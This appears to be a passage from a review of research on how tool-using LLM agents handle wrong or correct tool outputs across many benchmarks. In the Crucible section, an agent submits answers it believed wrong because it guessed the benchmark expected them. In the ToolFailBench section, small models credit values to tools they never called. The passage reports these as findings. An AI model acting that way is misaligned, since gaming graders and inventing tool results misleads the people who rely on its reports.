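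Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed a problem. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to about 1.3, which could be chance. With all faults pooled, agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed a problem and in 55.7% of those where they didn't. The pooled rates are misleading because agents nearly always notice a missing tool but seldom recover from it, while silent corruption is hard to notice and often leaves the final state unharmed.

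### Recovery rates need a fault-free comparison

The 60.4% recovery rate after silent corruption is close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state, so it doesn't show that one wrong value ruined four tasks in ten. Fault-free runs can differ because the models choose their words partly at random, and any difference in the final data counts. Agreement between fault-free runs ranged from 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model to 41.7% for three of the others.

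The fault-free rate is therefore the most that can be expected with a fault, and silent corruption fell only 2.9 points short of it. Timeouts and renamed parameters fell about 4 points short. A missing tool fell 23.4 points short and was the only fault with a clear effect on the final state. A tester who made one fault-free run per task and treated it as the right answer would have blamed all four faults for much ordinary variation. But with a baseline this noisy, the experiment could also miss a small but real effect.

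Silent faults can still do harm despite this result, because Kraishan's recovery measure covers what the agent did to the tools' data but not what it told the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the account is unchanged, so the run can count as fully recovered. When an agent's product is a report or a prediction, the measure omits the most important part, and the final message needs a separate check.

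### One wrong return, or nothing but wrong returns

The results of two studies that used HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions seem to conflict on how well agents cope with wrong evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* began with runs in which the agent had answered correctly. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of replacement, agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of scored runs. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues found that agents did far worse with wrong evidence than with none.

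The main difference is probably how long the wrong evidence lasted. Zhang and colleagues' main test corrupted every search. But when only the first search returned a wrong page, one that was on topic but didn't support the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1. That was less than 6 points below its score with correct evidence throughout, and well above the 22.3 it scored on the same questions without any evidence. When every search returned pages of this kind, its score fell to 9.5, much worse than with no evidence.

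A further result supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from an agent's first search whether the run would fail. Given one failed and one successful run, the model identified the failed one about 80% of the time. When accurate evidence followed a wrong first result, this fell to 52%, close to guessing. Later results evidently mattered more than the first search.

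Zhang and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of under 6 points in the test above, though the two tests may have used different wrong material. GPT-4o's performance fell much less with a single corrupted result but still collapsed when all the results were wrong. In that case it used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it seems to have kept searching when it would have done better to answer from its own knowledge.

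Persistent corruption did similar harm on FEVER, where the agent has to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Qwen2.5-7B got 84.2% right with correct evidence, 67.1% with no evidence and 11.0% with misleading evidence. A better search tool raised the model's HotpotQA score with correct evidence to 54.9, but its score with misleading evidence stayed at 4.8.

Timing doesn't explain everything. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, and some of its models were stronger. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct recovered 71% to 78% of the time. Some agents may also have known the answer without searching.

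In 54.8% of the scored runs, or about five in eight of the successful ones, the agent reached the right answer without ever saying that earlier evidence had been wrong. It may have recognised the error and not mentioned it, or later evidence may have outweighed the faulty evidence. The final answer is the same in both cases, but only an agent that recognises errors can be expected to cope when no better evidence turns up.

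Expressions of doubt aren't a reliable sign of this ability. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to follow the misleading evidence and fail when its first step contained more hedging words.

### When the agent must go back for the right value

*SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark about what fault-injection tests can prove, distinguishes runs by whether the calls after a planted error reveal the truth in time, only after the error has influenced the agent's actions, or never. Two runs with the same fault and outcome can give the agent very different chances to discover the error.

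In a HotpotQA run where later searches return correct results, the agent may come across the right fact while looking for something else. Many practical tools give the agent no such chance. If a booking tool returns the wrong price, the price may not appear in any later step, so the agent has to become suspicious and query the tool again to catch the error.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this harder case with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result, built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The faults are either loud or silent, and either permanent or transient, meaning that calling the tool again fixes them. The silent faults always change a value that a later tool needs, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring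 them.

Zhu and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent retries after a transient fault, finds another route after a permanent one, or stops and reports the problem when no route exists. The rate includes only runs in which the agent actually met the fault. These are the averages for nine models, all of which had a prompt warning them that tools might fail:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
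| Loud fault | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered in only 27.7% of the silent-fault runs where one more call to the same tool would have returned the right value. On average, their recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for loud ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults only because agents also handled loud permanent faults badly.

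Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks with no fault, 49.0% with a transient loud fault and 5.8% with a transient silent one.

Zhu and colleagues had a language model write these faults and told it to make each one detectable by common sense, such as a negative number of items in stock, or weather for Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. The low recovery therefore can't be explained by the wrong values looking plausible. However, the prompt told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. Even an agent that knew Beijing's time zone couldn't correct a wrong value itself and had to get the right one from a tool. Agents in the HotpotQA studies could use their own knowledge, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

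Agents also had trouble stopping. When a task has a single chain of tools and no substitutes, the right response to a permanent fault is to give up and explain why. With a loud permanent fault and no warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 13.8% of runs on these tasks, compared with 50.0% on tasks that offered a direct substitute for the broken tool.

Larger models are better at completing tasks but only slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.9-point rise in success on fault-free runs and a 4.9-point rise in recovery. Six models from four developers are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that builders shouldn't count on a larger model to recover much better.

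### How far one wrong argument spreads

A working tool still returns the wrong value if the call contains a wrong argument. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) used AgentProp-Bench, a set of calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks with simulated tools, to measure how much harm this does. After the agent wrote its first call, the software changed one argument to another valid one, so an agent that asked about London might receive Manchester's weather. The agent could still notice the error and call again.

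Each of these runs has a partner, in which the same model does the same task without the change. The effect is the difference between the two error rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{changed}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unchanged})$$

Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the error rate was 52.4% in the unchanged runs and 74.5% in the runs with a changed argument, a rise of 22.0 points. Only the changed run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the unchanged run was wrong in 47. The 22.0-point difference accounts for this ordinary variation between runs, whereas counting only the 286 pairs would not.

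Many agents never received a wrong value, because they called no tool or made a call that the tool rejected. In runs where the changed call ran and no call failed, errors rose by 44.7 points, and agents failed 67% of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. This larger increase is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because it depends on how the agents behaved after the change. Agents rarely repeated the call with the right argument.

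The seven models are older ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and the set-up caused some of their failures. The prompt didn't list the tools' arguments, and if a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the software took the answer and didn't run the call. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this constantly and made no successful call in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error. Its error rate barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%, so reporting only the change would have made it look very robust.

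The scoring method mattered just as much. Gurram's main scores come from a program that checks the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer against what the tools should have returned. When three language models compared the answers with short descriptions of the tasks, the same pairs showed an effect of only 2.5 points. A simple word-matching score showed a small improvement, because an answer about the wrong city still shared words with the reference text. Earlier versions of the paper gave a probability of about 0.62 that an error would spread. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the result it was supposed to measure was partly built into the old scoring rule.

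### A scientific pipeline without planted faults

In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the error deliberately. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) looked for errors that arise on their own when an agent does research. They gave 18 astrophysics tasks to CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several language-model agents plan an analysis, write code and run it.

Fourteen of the tasks used CAMB, a program that calculates what the radiation left over from the early universe should look like, given the universe's properties. A run first had to produce a file with at least two columns of numbers, covering at least 95% of the expected range and containing at least 95% of the expected number of points. An automated pipeline might make roughly these checks before passing a file on, but they don't test whether the numbers are right. Rawat and Flek therefore also scored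 the settings in the agent's code and how closely its curve matched a reference curve, each from 0 to 1, and multiplied the two scores.

With access to CAMB's documentation, the system averaged 0.85, and without it the score was close to zero. A result needed only 0.5 on each of the two scores to be labeled "correct". The main kind of failure was code that ran properly but produced a plausible, inaccurate result. Some of these errors come from a missing unit conversion, which can leave a curve with the right shape but the wrong height. The researchers could find these errors because they had reference curves, which a scientist working on a new problem would not have.

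The other four tasks were closer to real research, and in two of them the data could not determine the answer. In one, the agent had to use the brightness of exploding stars to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. The stars' apparent brightness depends on both the expansion rate and their true brightness, so many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. A reliable agent should report that the expansion rate can't be determined without a separate measurement of distance.

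Here a score for accuracy could reward the wrong behaviour. For each quantity, Rawat and Flek compared the agent's estimate $\hat{\theta}$ with a published value $\theta^*$ and its uncertainty $\sigma^*$:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{\theta} - \theta^*|}{3\sigma^*}\right)$$

An agent that reported the familiar published expansion rate would get full marks, even though its analysis didn't support that number. The researchers therefore separately assessed whether the agent admitted the limits of its data and whether its results made physical sense. In these harder tasks, it often produced physically inconsistent estimates without identifying the problem. Four tasks can't show how common such failures are in science generally, but these occurred without anyone tampering with the tools, and the output gave no warning.

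## Testing whether an agent discards correct results

Planted errors reveal agents that trust a tool too readily, but finding agents that trust it too little requires a tool that returns a correct value far from the model's own estimate. Suppose the solubility predictor correctly returns −5.2 for a compound that looks like an ordinary drug, and the model's own estimate is near −3. If the agent reports about 6 micromoles per litre, it used the tool's value. If it reports about 1 millimole per litre, it did not. The two values have to differ because an agent whose own estimate was already −5.2 would give the same answer with or without the tool.

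A wrong answer in this test doesn't prove that the agent rejected the result. Four causes give the same final score, and only the log separates them:

| Cause | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The agent never called the tool | No completed call |
| The agent never read the value | A completed call, with the value in a file or section that the agent didn't open |
| The agent misread the value | The value in the agent's context, and a garbled version or a neighbouring value in the answer |
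| The agent read the value and rejected it | The value in the agent's context, sometimes with a remark about it, and a different value in the answer |

Only the last of these is wrongful rejection, and making an agent trust its tools more would do little for the other three. Most tool-use benchmarks don't distinguish between the four. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* points out that the well-known benchmarks score planning, tool calls and final answers, so even an invented result and an honest report of failure get the same score if neither gives the correct answer.

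### Traps for a model's memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model has probably memorized, such as an unfamiliar share price. The other 250 are controls, in which the agent has the same tools but doesn't need them.

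The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the software adds the prepared return directly to the conversation, so the model can't miss the value by failing to open a file. The model must then answer without further calls. A fixed rule and two language models vote on a label for each answer. The table below shows the results for six of the 19 models, in percent. The last column covers the controls, and the others cover the tasks that need a tool.

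| Model | Used the result | Never called | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

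For all 17 models outside the Llama family, values were missing most often because the agent never made a valid call. This happened on 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks, while the agents ignored a result on only 0.7% to 5.5%. Models with the same overall score can also fail for different reasons. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both used the result on 79.3% of tasks, but Claude ignored results about six times as often.

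These percentages are out of all 750 tasks, including those where the model didn't call the tool. Among tasks with a call, GPT-5.4-mini ignored the result in about 6.4% and Llama-3.1-8B in about 38%. The "ignored" label covers both misreading a result and rejecting it. Rejection is the likelier explanation because the returns were short, but Soni doesn't claim to know where the competing value came from.

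An agent's answer may not reveal that it skipped a tool call. Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, out of the main comparison because neither completed any clean calls. In several cases, they still wrote answers that attributed plausible values to a named tool. Mistral-7B's failure to complete clean calls may have been partly due to the software that extracts tool calls from the model's text.

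Agents seemed to ignore results most often in finance. Under the fixed rule alone, the median rate among the 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have plausible share prices and company values in memory, which compete with the tool's figures. However, the fixed rule can count a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, and the rule and the two language models agreed least about finance, so scoring errors may explain some of the gap.

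The tool in this benchmark is right only because the tester has decided it is. An agent that remembers one share price and receives another faces much the same conflict as the agents that knew about Laika, but Soni counts siding with the tool as correct, whereas Yang and colleagues count it as adopting an error. Used alone, this test has the same weakness as a test with only wrong returns, because an agent that copied everything would never ignore a result.

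### A result in a file the agent didn't open

When a tool produces a long output, many agent systems save it to a file and give the model a pointer or a preview. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects accuracy. They used PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator that calculates properties such as the acidity of a solution. PHREEQC reports can exceed 800,000 characters.

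The agents answered 158 four-choice questions, each about one quantity from a simulation that they had to set up and run. When the answers were numbers, the wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate was too imprecise to identify the right one. In one condition, the software pasted the simulator's report into the conversation, shortening it if it was very long. In the other, the software returned a table of contents, and the agent had to open the lines it wanted.

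PHREEQC gives the same output every time it runs the same input. The researchers could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulations from the logged runs and locate each failure without a human or model judge. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they recorded three rates:

- $p$, the share of runs in which one of the agent's own simulations printed the correct value
- $s$, the share of those in which the agent then saw it
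- $c$, the share of those in which it answered with it

If $u$ is the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without having seen the value, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u$$

| Model | How the report arrived | Computed it ($p$) | Saw it ($s$) | Answered with it ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted in | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
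| GPT-5.2 | Pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted in | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but when they had to look it up, they saw it less often and answered with it less often. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions fell by 11.4 points, of which 7.7 were lost at the last step, answering with the correct value.

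The agents often read a second file instead of the report. An agent can ask PHREEQC to write chosen quantities to this file, with more digits than the report shows. When given a table of contents for the report, the three GPT models opened no part of the report in 42% to 60% of runs, and usually read the second file instead. In one run, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of water after a small addition of sulfuric acid. The report gave 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The agent read only the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750.

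When truncating and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated number in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. In other runs, the agent's file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, so the agent never received the correct value.

To confirm that how the report was delivered was the cause, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs at the first successful simulation. They then continued each run both with the report pasted in and with the table of contents, without allowing new simulations. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5).

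Across all 158 questions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, but changed by less than one point for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs, but it also computed the correct value more often with the table of contents. The two effects roughly cancelled, so a tester who looked only at its accuracy would have missed the problem.

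Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative file almost eliminated the problem. They skipped the report in fewer than 2% of runs and, once they had seen the correct value, answered with it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 81.6%, about eight points above its other runs. Pasting in every report that fitted also restored the agents' use of the correct value once they had seen it. Telling the agents how to round did not consistently improve results, so poor rounding alone can't explain the loss.

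Much of the loss comes from the multiple-choice format. A pH of 2.75065 is a good answer in most practical settings. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the number itself, 87 of the 97 answers it gave without opening the report had more digits than the report prints. The agents weren't distrusting the simulator, because the second file was also its output. But if that file contains a different quantity or an intermediate step, answering from it can cause a serious error, which a builder can find only by checking which file the agent read before answering.

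### Misreading a long return

An agent can have a tool's whole output in its context and still take the wrong value from it. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested this step by itself in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* They asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real outputs from services for hotel booking, car rental, flight seats, company filings and shoe shopping. The outputs were in JSON, a format that nests labeled fields inside one another, and averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters depending on the service.

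Because the researchers supplied the data, no model could fail by skipping a tool call. The models also had little reason to reject the data, since none would remember which seats were free on a particular flight. The best accuracy was still only about 77%. That score required a nearly exact match, so some errors were probably extra words or formatting. But every model scored well below 90% even under the most lenient scoring.

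Models were less accurate on longer returns. When the researchers increased the length from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, an open-weight model. Models did better when the relevant record was near the end of the return.

GPT-4o could answer questions about a tool's output either directly or by writing a short program to extract the answer. The better method depended on whether the question required one field, every entry that met a condition, or a calculation over several entries. Writing a program changed 40% of the answers to calculation questions from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. On single-field questions, it changed 1% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. A program can fail over a detail such as a price stored as text that begins with "USD", which a model would detect if it read the entry directly.

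The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much weaker than those of 2026, so current agents probably make fewer of these errors. The method still helps separate misreading a result from rejecting it. If an agent gets 10% of such neutral questions wrong, a similar share of missing values in a trap test may be due to misreading rather than distrust of the tool.

### When the model and the tool disagree

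To study when a model rejects a tool's result, a tester needs to know what the model believed before it saw that result. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked each model every question twice, once with instructions to use only its internal memory and once with instructions to use only external tools and describe how it used them. They excluded responses that broke these instructions. If the two remaining answers differed, they counted the question as a tool-memory conflict, then showed the model both answers and asked it to settle the conflict.

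This gives two measures of bias. Memory bias is the rate of wrongful rejection, or how often the model goes with its memory when only the tool-based answer was right. Tool bias is how often it goes with the tool when only the memory answer was right. This resembles the override rate, except that nobody planted the errors.

The questions came from five public benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows each outcome as a percentage of all questions.

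| Model | In conflict | Only the tool-based answer right | Only the memory answer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

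Cheng and colleagues also report an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the simple mean of these seven rows is about 40%, so the individual rows are safer to use than the reported average.

GPT-4o's tool-based answer differed from its answer from memory on 14.1% of questions. In these conflicts, the tool-based answer was right about half the time (7.2 of the 14.1 points), the answer from memory about a fifth of the time (2.7) and neither the remaining 30% (4.2). On another 74.2% of questions, the two answers matched and were correct. GPT-4o would therefore have scored 81.4% by always using the tool-based answer and 76.9% by always using its answer from memory. Perfect judgement about when to overrule the tool would have given a score of 84.1%, only 2.7 points more than never overruling it.

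The same policy would have hurt other models. Qwen2.5 72B would have scored 70.6% by always taking the tool-based answer and 73.9% by always taking its own. QwQ would have scored 26.7% and 54.5%, respectively. QwQ's tools are unlikely to have been wrong so often. The "tool-based answer" is what the model wrote after using its tools, so it includes the effects of every wrong argument and misread return. A high conflict rate may be better evidence of how badly a model uses tools than of how well it remembers facts.

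The two answers can also agree and both be wrong. GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer both times on 9.4% of questions, and a check that detects only conflicts would miss all of these errors.

### Results that chemistry agents set aside

Cases in chemistry are harder because the agent has many tools and strong expectations about what usually happens. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 tasks that involved designing molecules, planning how to make them, running simulations and interpreting measurements. The agents had 75 chemistry tools, and fixed rules scored their work from 0 to 1. The best model, GLM-5.3, averaged 0.545 with tools and 0.239 without, so the agents were using many of the tools' results.

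In one task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify an unknown compound from measurements and its molecular formula, which gives the number of each kind of atom. A tool reported that the agent's favourite candidate had a different formula, which ruled it out. The agent still trusted its own expectation over this result and ranked the candidate first, describing it as the "most plausible real compound". It ranked a candidate with the correct formula second, but only the first choice counted. A developer could prevent this particular error by having code reject any submission with the wrong formula.

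Liu and colleagues call this a recurring pattern but don't report how often agents disregard a tool's result. Their error counts group wrong formulas with other broken requirements. They do count a related failure on seven design tasks that asked for a molecule that can't exist, where the correct response was to submit nothing. Agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, in some cases after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". The count doesn't separate out the attempts in which the agent had recognised the problem.

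In the second case, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a reaction, meaning how much of the possible product the reaction produces. The reaction used a palladium catalyst, and the mixture included an additive called an isoxazole. The agent considered that the additive might poison the catalyst, which would stop the reaction. It then dismissed the idea as "speculative", called the additive "mostly innocuous" and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%.

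This error was common. For reactions with measured yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points, and every model's average prediction was higher than the average measured yield. The best model at this task did no better than a constant guess of 83%. But these figures don't measure whether agents rejected tool results. In a similar run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted 88% for a reaction that yielded 1.0%, and none of its seven tool calls had returned anything about yield. The agents gave too little weight to a warning sign in the question because they expected such reactions to work.

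An agent may also discard a correct result because it guesses that the benchmark expects a different one. GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein during a simulation. It found that the simulation's boundary had split the protein in two, corrected for this and obtained movements of up to 0.23 nanometres, which matched the reference. It then guessed that the benchmark's answer might not include the correction, and submitted its earlier, uncorrected figures of up to 2.27 nanometres.

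Overruling a tool was sometimes the right decision. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to identify another compound from its fragments, and a scoring tool rated the wrong candidate slightly higher, at 0.907 against 0.892. The agent correctly chose the other candidate because a particular fragment fitted its side chain. In another task, GLM-5.3 had to predict when a compound would emerge from a separation column. The best-rated model in its calibration tool predicted 3.06 minutes, but a similar compound had taken 3.34 minutes, so the agent answered 3.9. The agent's answer was within the allowed half-minute of the measured time, 3.70 minutes, but the tool's was not. A test that counted every rejection of a tool's result as an error would have marked both of these answers wrong, so a tester has to check first that the tool's result is correct.

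## Which wrong values models notice, including physically impossible ones

An agent needs a reason to overrule its tool, and some wrong values are easier to recognize than others. If a search tool returns "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, the agent can tell from the question alone that the answer is wrong. It can't detect the error from the number itself when a solubility predictor returns −3.2 instead of −5.2.

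### Six kinds of wrong value

The table puts wrong values in order of how much an agent must know to catch them, starting with the least.

| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | "11" as the name of a chancellor | The question |
| Wrong sign | −15,720 for 120 × 131 | The signs of the inputs |
| Wrong order of magnitude | 157,200 for 120 × 131 | A rough estimate |
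| Breach of a known bound | A reaction yield of 130% | The bound |
| Breach of a relation between values | A pedestrian at two places 7 km apart within 10 minutes | The other values and the rule that connects them |
| Plausible but false | A log solubility of −3.2 instead of −5.2 | A second source or a measurement |

The kinds of wrong values overlap. A negative mass, for example, has the wrong sign and is also below the minimum possible value. A sign can indicate an error only when the correct sign is known, so checking it works for the product of two positive numbers but not for a temperature in Celsius, which can be positive or negative.

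The tests show a less clear pattern than we would see if agents checked every tool output against everything they knew. Such agents would accept few errors of the first five kinds and many of the last kind.

### Answers of the wrong type and invented answers

In their search test, Yang and colleagues planted plausible answers, which agents adopted 68.0% of the time, and two less plausible kinds. One kind was the correct answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for a question that asked for a chancellor. The other was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an extreme number or date, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

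Agents adopted the unrelated answers in 12.6% of runs and the invented or extreme ones in 36.9%. On questions the models could answer without searching, the rates were 6.6% and 26.8%. Agents were much better at rejecting answers that didn't fit the question than answers that fitted it but were invented or extreme.

It is partly reasonable for agents to adopt these values. The invented names use syllables that follow real naming conventions, and an agent can't rule out a new chancellor just because the name is unfamiliar. The year 54543, however, is impossible for a past event. The 36.9% combines both cases, so it doesn't show how often agents adopted an impossible date.

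On questions it could answer by itself, Gemini-3.7-flash adopted 0.9% of the unrelated answers but 17.7% of the invented or extreme ones, close to its 21.3% for plausible answers. Even the 12.6% average for unrelated answers is high if most of them were as obviously wrong as "11", but some probably weren't, because swapping answers between 418 questions will sometimes replace one person's name with another's.

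A less conspicuous version of the sub-agent test kept the original summary intact and added one false claim, for example that *Attention Is All You Need* shows that the Transformer can summarise documents effectively. Agents repeated the added claim in 27.3% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because an agent that was shortening the summary could drop the claim without doubting it.

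### Wrong signs and wrong sizes

The code-executor test, in which half of the wrong numbers also had the wrong sign, separates errors of sign from errors of size. Agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with a reversed sign. The models differed widely:

| Model | Adopted when the sign was kept | Adopted when the sign was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6.9% | 2.9% |
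| Gemini-3.7-flash | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.2% | 16.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 77.1% | 43.8% |

Gemma-4-31B never adopted a number with a reversed sign, although it adopted four in ten of the other wrong numbers. GPT-5.4-nano adopted more than four in ten of the numbers with a reversed sign.

The type of calculation also mattered. Agents adopted 13.0% of the wrong sums and 15.8% of the wrong remainders, but 36.6% of the wrong quotients, 42.7% of the wrong products, 48.0% of the wrong powers and 57.1% of the wrong logarithms. These rates probably reflect how easily a model can estimate the answer itself, which is much easier for a sum than for a logarithm. When the sign was correct, agents adopted 20.5% of the wrong sums and 64.4% of the wrong products. Combined with the overall rates, this implies that they adopted about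 5% of the sums and 21% of the products whose sign was reversed, even though the sign of a product follows from the signs of its two factors without any arithmetic.

The exponentiation problems provide a small test of whether models notice impossible values. Yang and colleagues used only positive numbers in these problems, and a positive number raised to any power is positive, so every output with a reversed sign was impossible. Gemma-4-31B rejected all of these but adopted 48.0% of the wrong powers overall. Only about half of the wrong outputs were positive, so it must have adopted nearly all of those, and it seems to have checked little besides the sign.

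DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted 78.0% of the wrong power values. Even if it adopted every positive one, it must also have adopted at least half of the negative ones. In a few of these cases, though, it may have adopted a positive value that a later call returned, since the scoring counts any wrong number from the executor during the run.

Agents noticed errors in a number's size less often than errors in its sign. In a second version of the test, the software multiplied or divided each number by a factor between about 2 and 101, and about half of the factors were larger than 11. Agents still adopted 24.5% of these wrong values, compared with 35.5% when the error was at most a factor of two. Gemini-3.7-flash adopted only 0.7% of the large errors and 8.3% of the small ones, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted large errors almost as often as small ones (54.7% against 60.4%).

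Sun and colleagues found the same order in 2024 when they gave five models a broken calculator. Wrong digits and wrong magnitudes sharply reduced the accuracy of all five, but GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, the two strongest, lost much less accuracy when the sign was reversed. Newer models notice more errors, but they still catch a wrong sign more easily than a wrong magnitude.

### Ordinary values that can't be true together

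In the arithmetic tests, an agent needed only the question and the number to find the error. In scientific work, every value may be normal and only the combination impossible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, describe a pedestrian whose GPS record moved about 7 km in 10 minutes. Both positions are valid and so are both times, but together they imply

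$$v = \frac{7\ \text{km}}{10\ \text{min}} = 42\ \text{km/h}$$

The fastest sprinters reach this speed for only a few seconds. The model relied on a tool that did not check speed, so an impossible record could pass all of the tool's checks.

When a record's positions and times imply that a pedestrian moved too fast for someone on foot, the record doesn't show which value is wrong. A position or time may be faulty, or the person may have boarded a bus, in which case only the word "pedestrian" is wrong. The model should report the conflict rather than guess at a correction.

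The benchmark as a whole suggests that agents find such decisions hard. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one it should decline or query. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, with 59.5%. But the eight kinds of trigger include missing details, ambiguous requests and unsuitable tools, so this score measures much more than whether agents notice impossible data.

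### Experiments that can't work

In *PHYSDOX*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested impossible combinations more directly by giving models written plans for experiments that measure body signals, such as heart rate, muscle activity and blood pressure. The models had to label each plan as valid, as having a minor issue, or as having a fatal fault that would stop the experiment from working or make it unacceptable. They called no tools, although in some runs they also received a report from a simple rule-checking program.

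One example concerns the electrical activity of muscles. A plan samples the signal 500 times per second, although the signal contains frequencies up to 500 Hz. To recover a signal with a highest frequency of $f_{\max}$, the sampling rate $f_s$ must satisfy

$$f_s > 2 f_{\max}$$

The plan therefore needs more than 1,000 samples per second. At 500, high frequencies show up as false low ones, and no later processing can separate them from the real ones. Neither number looks odd by itself, so even a model that knows the rule has to check one against the other.

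The main test set contained 683 plans, of which 377 had a fatal fault, 74 had a minor issue and 232 were valid. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each with four prompting methods. Two specialists who had not helped to label the plans did the same task. The table shows how often each failed to label a fatal fault as fatal. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a vote over three answers, had the best overall score of the 24 combinations of model and prompting method.

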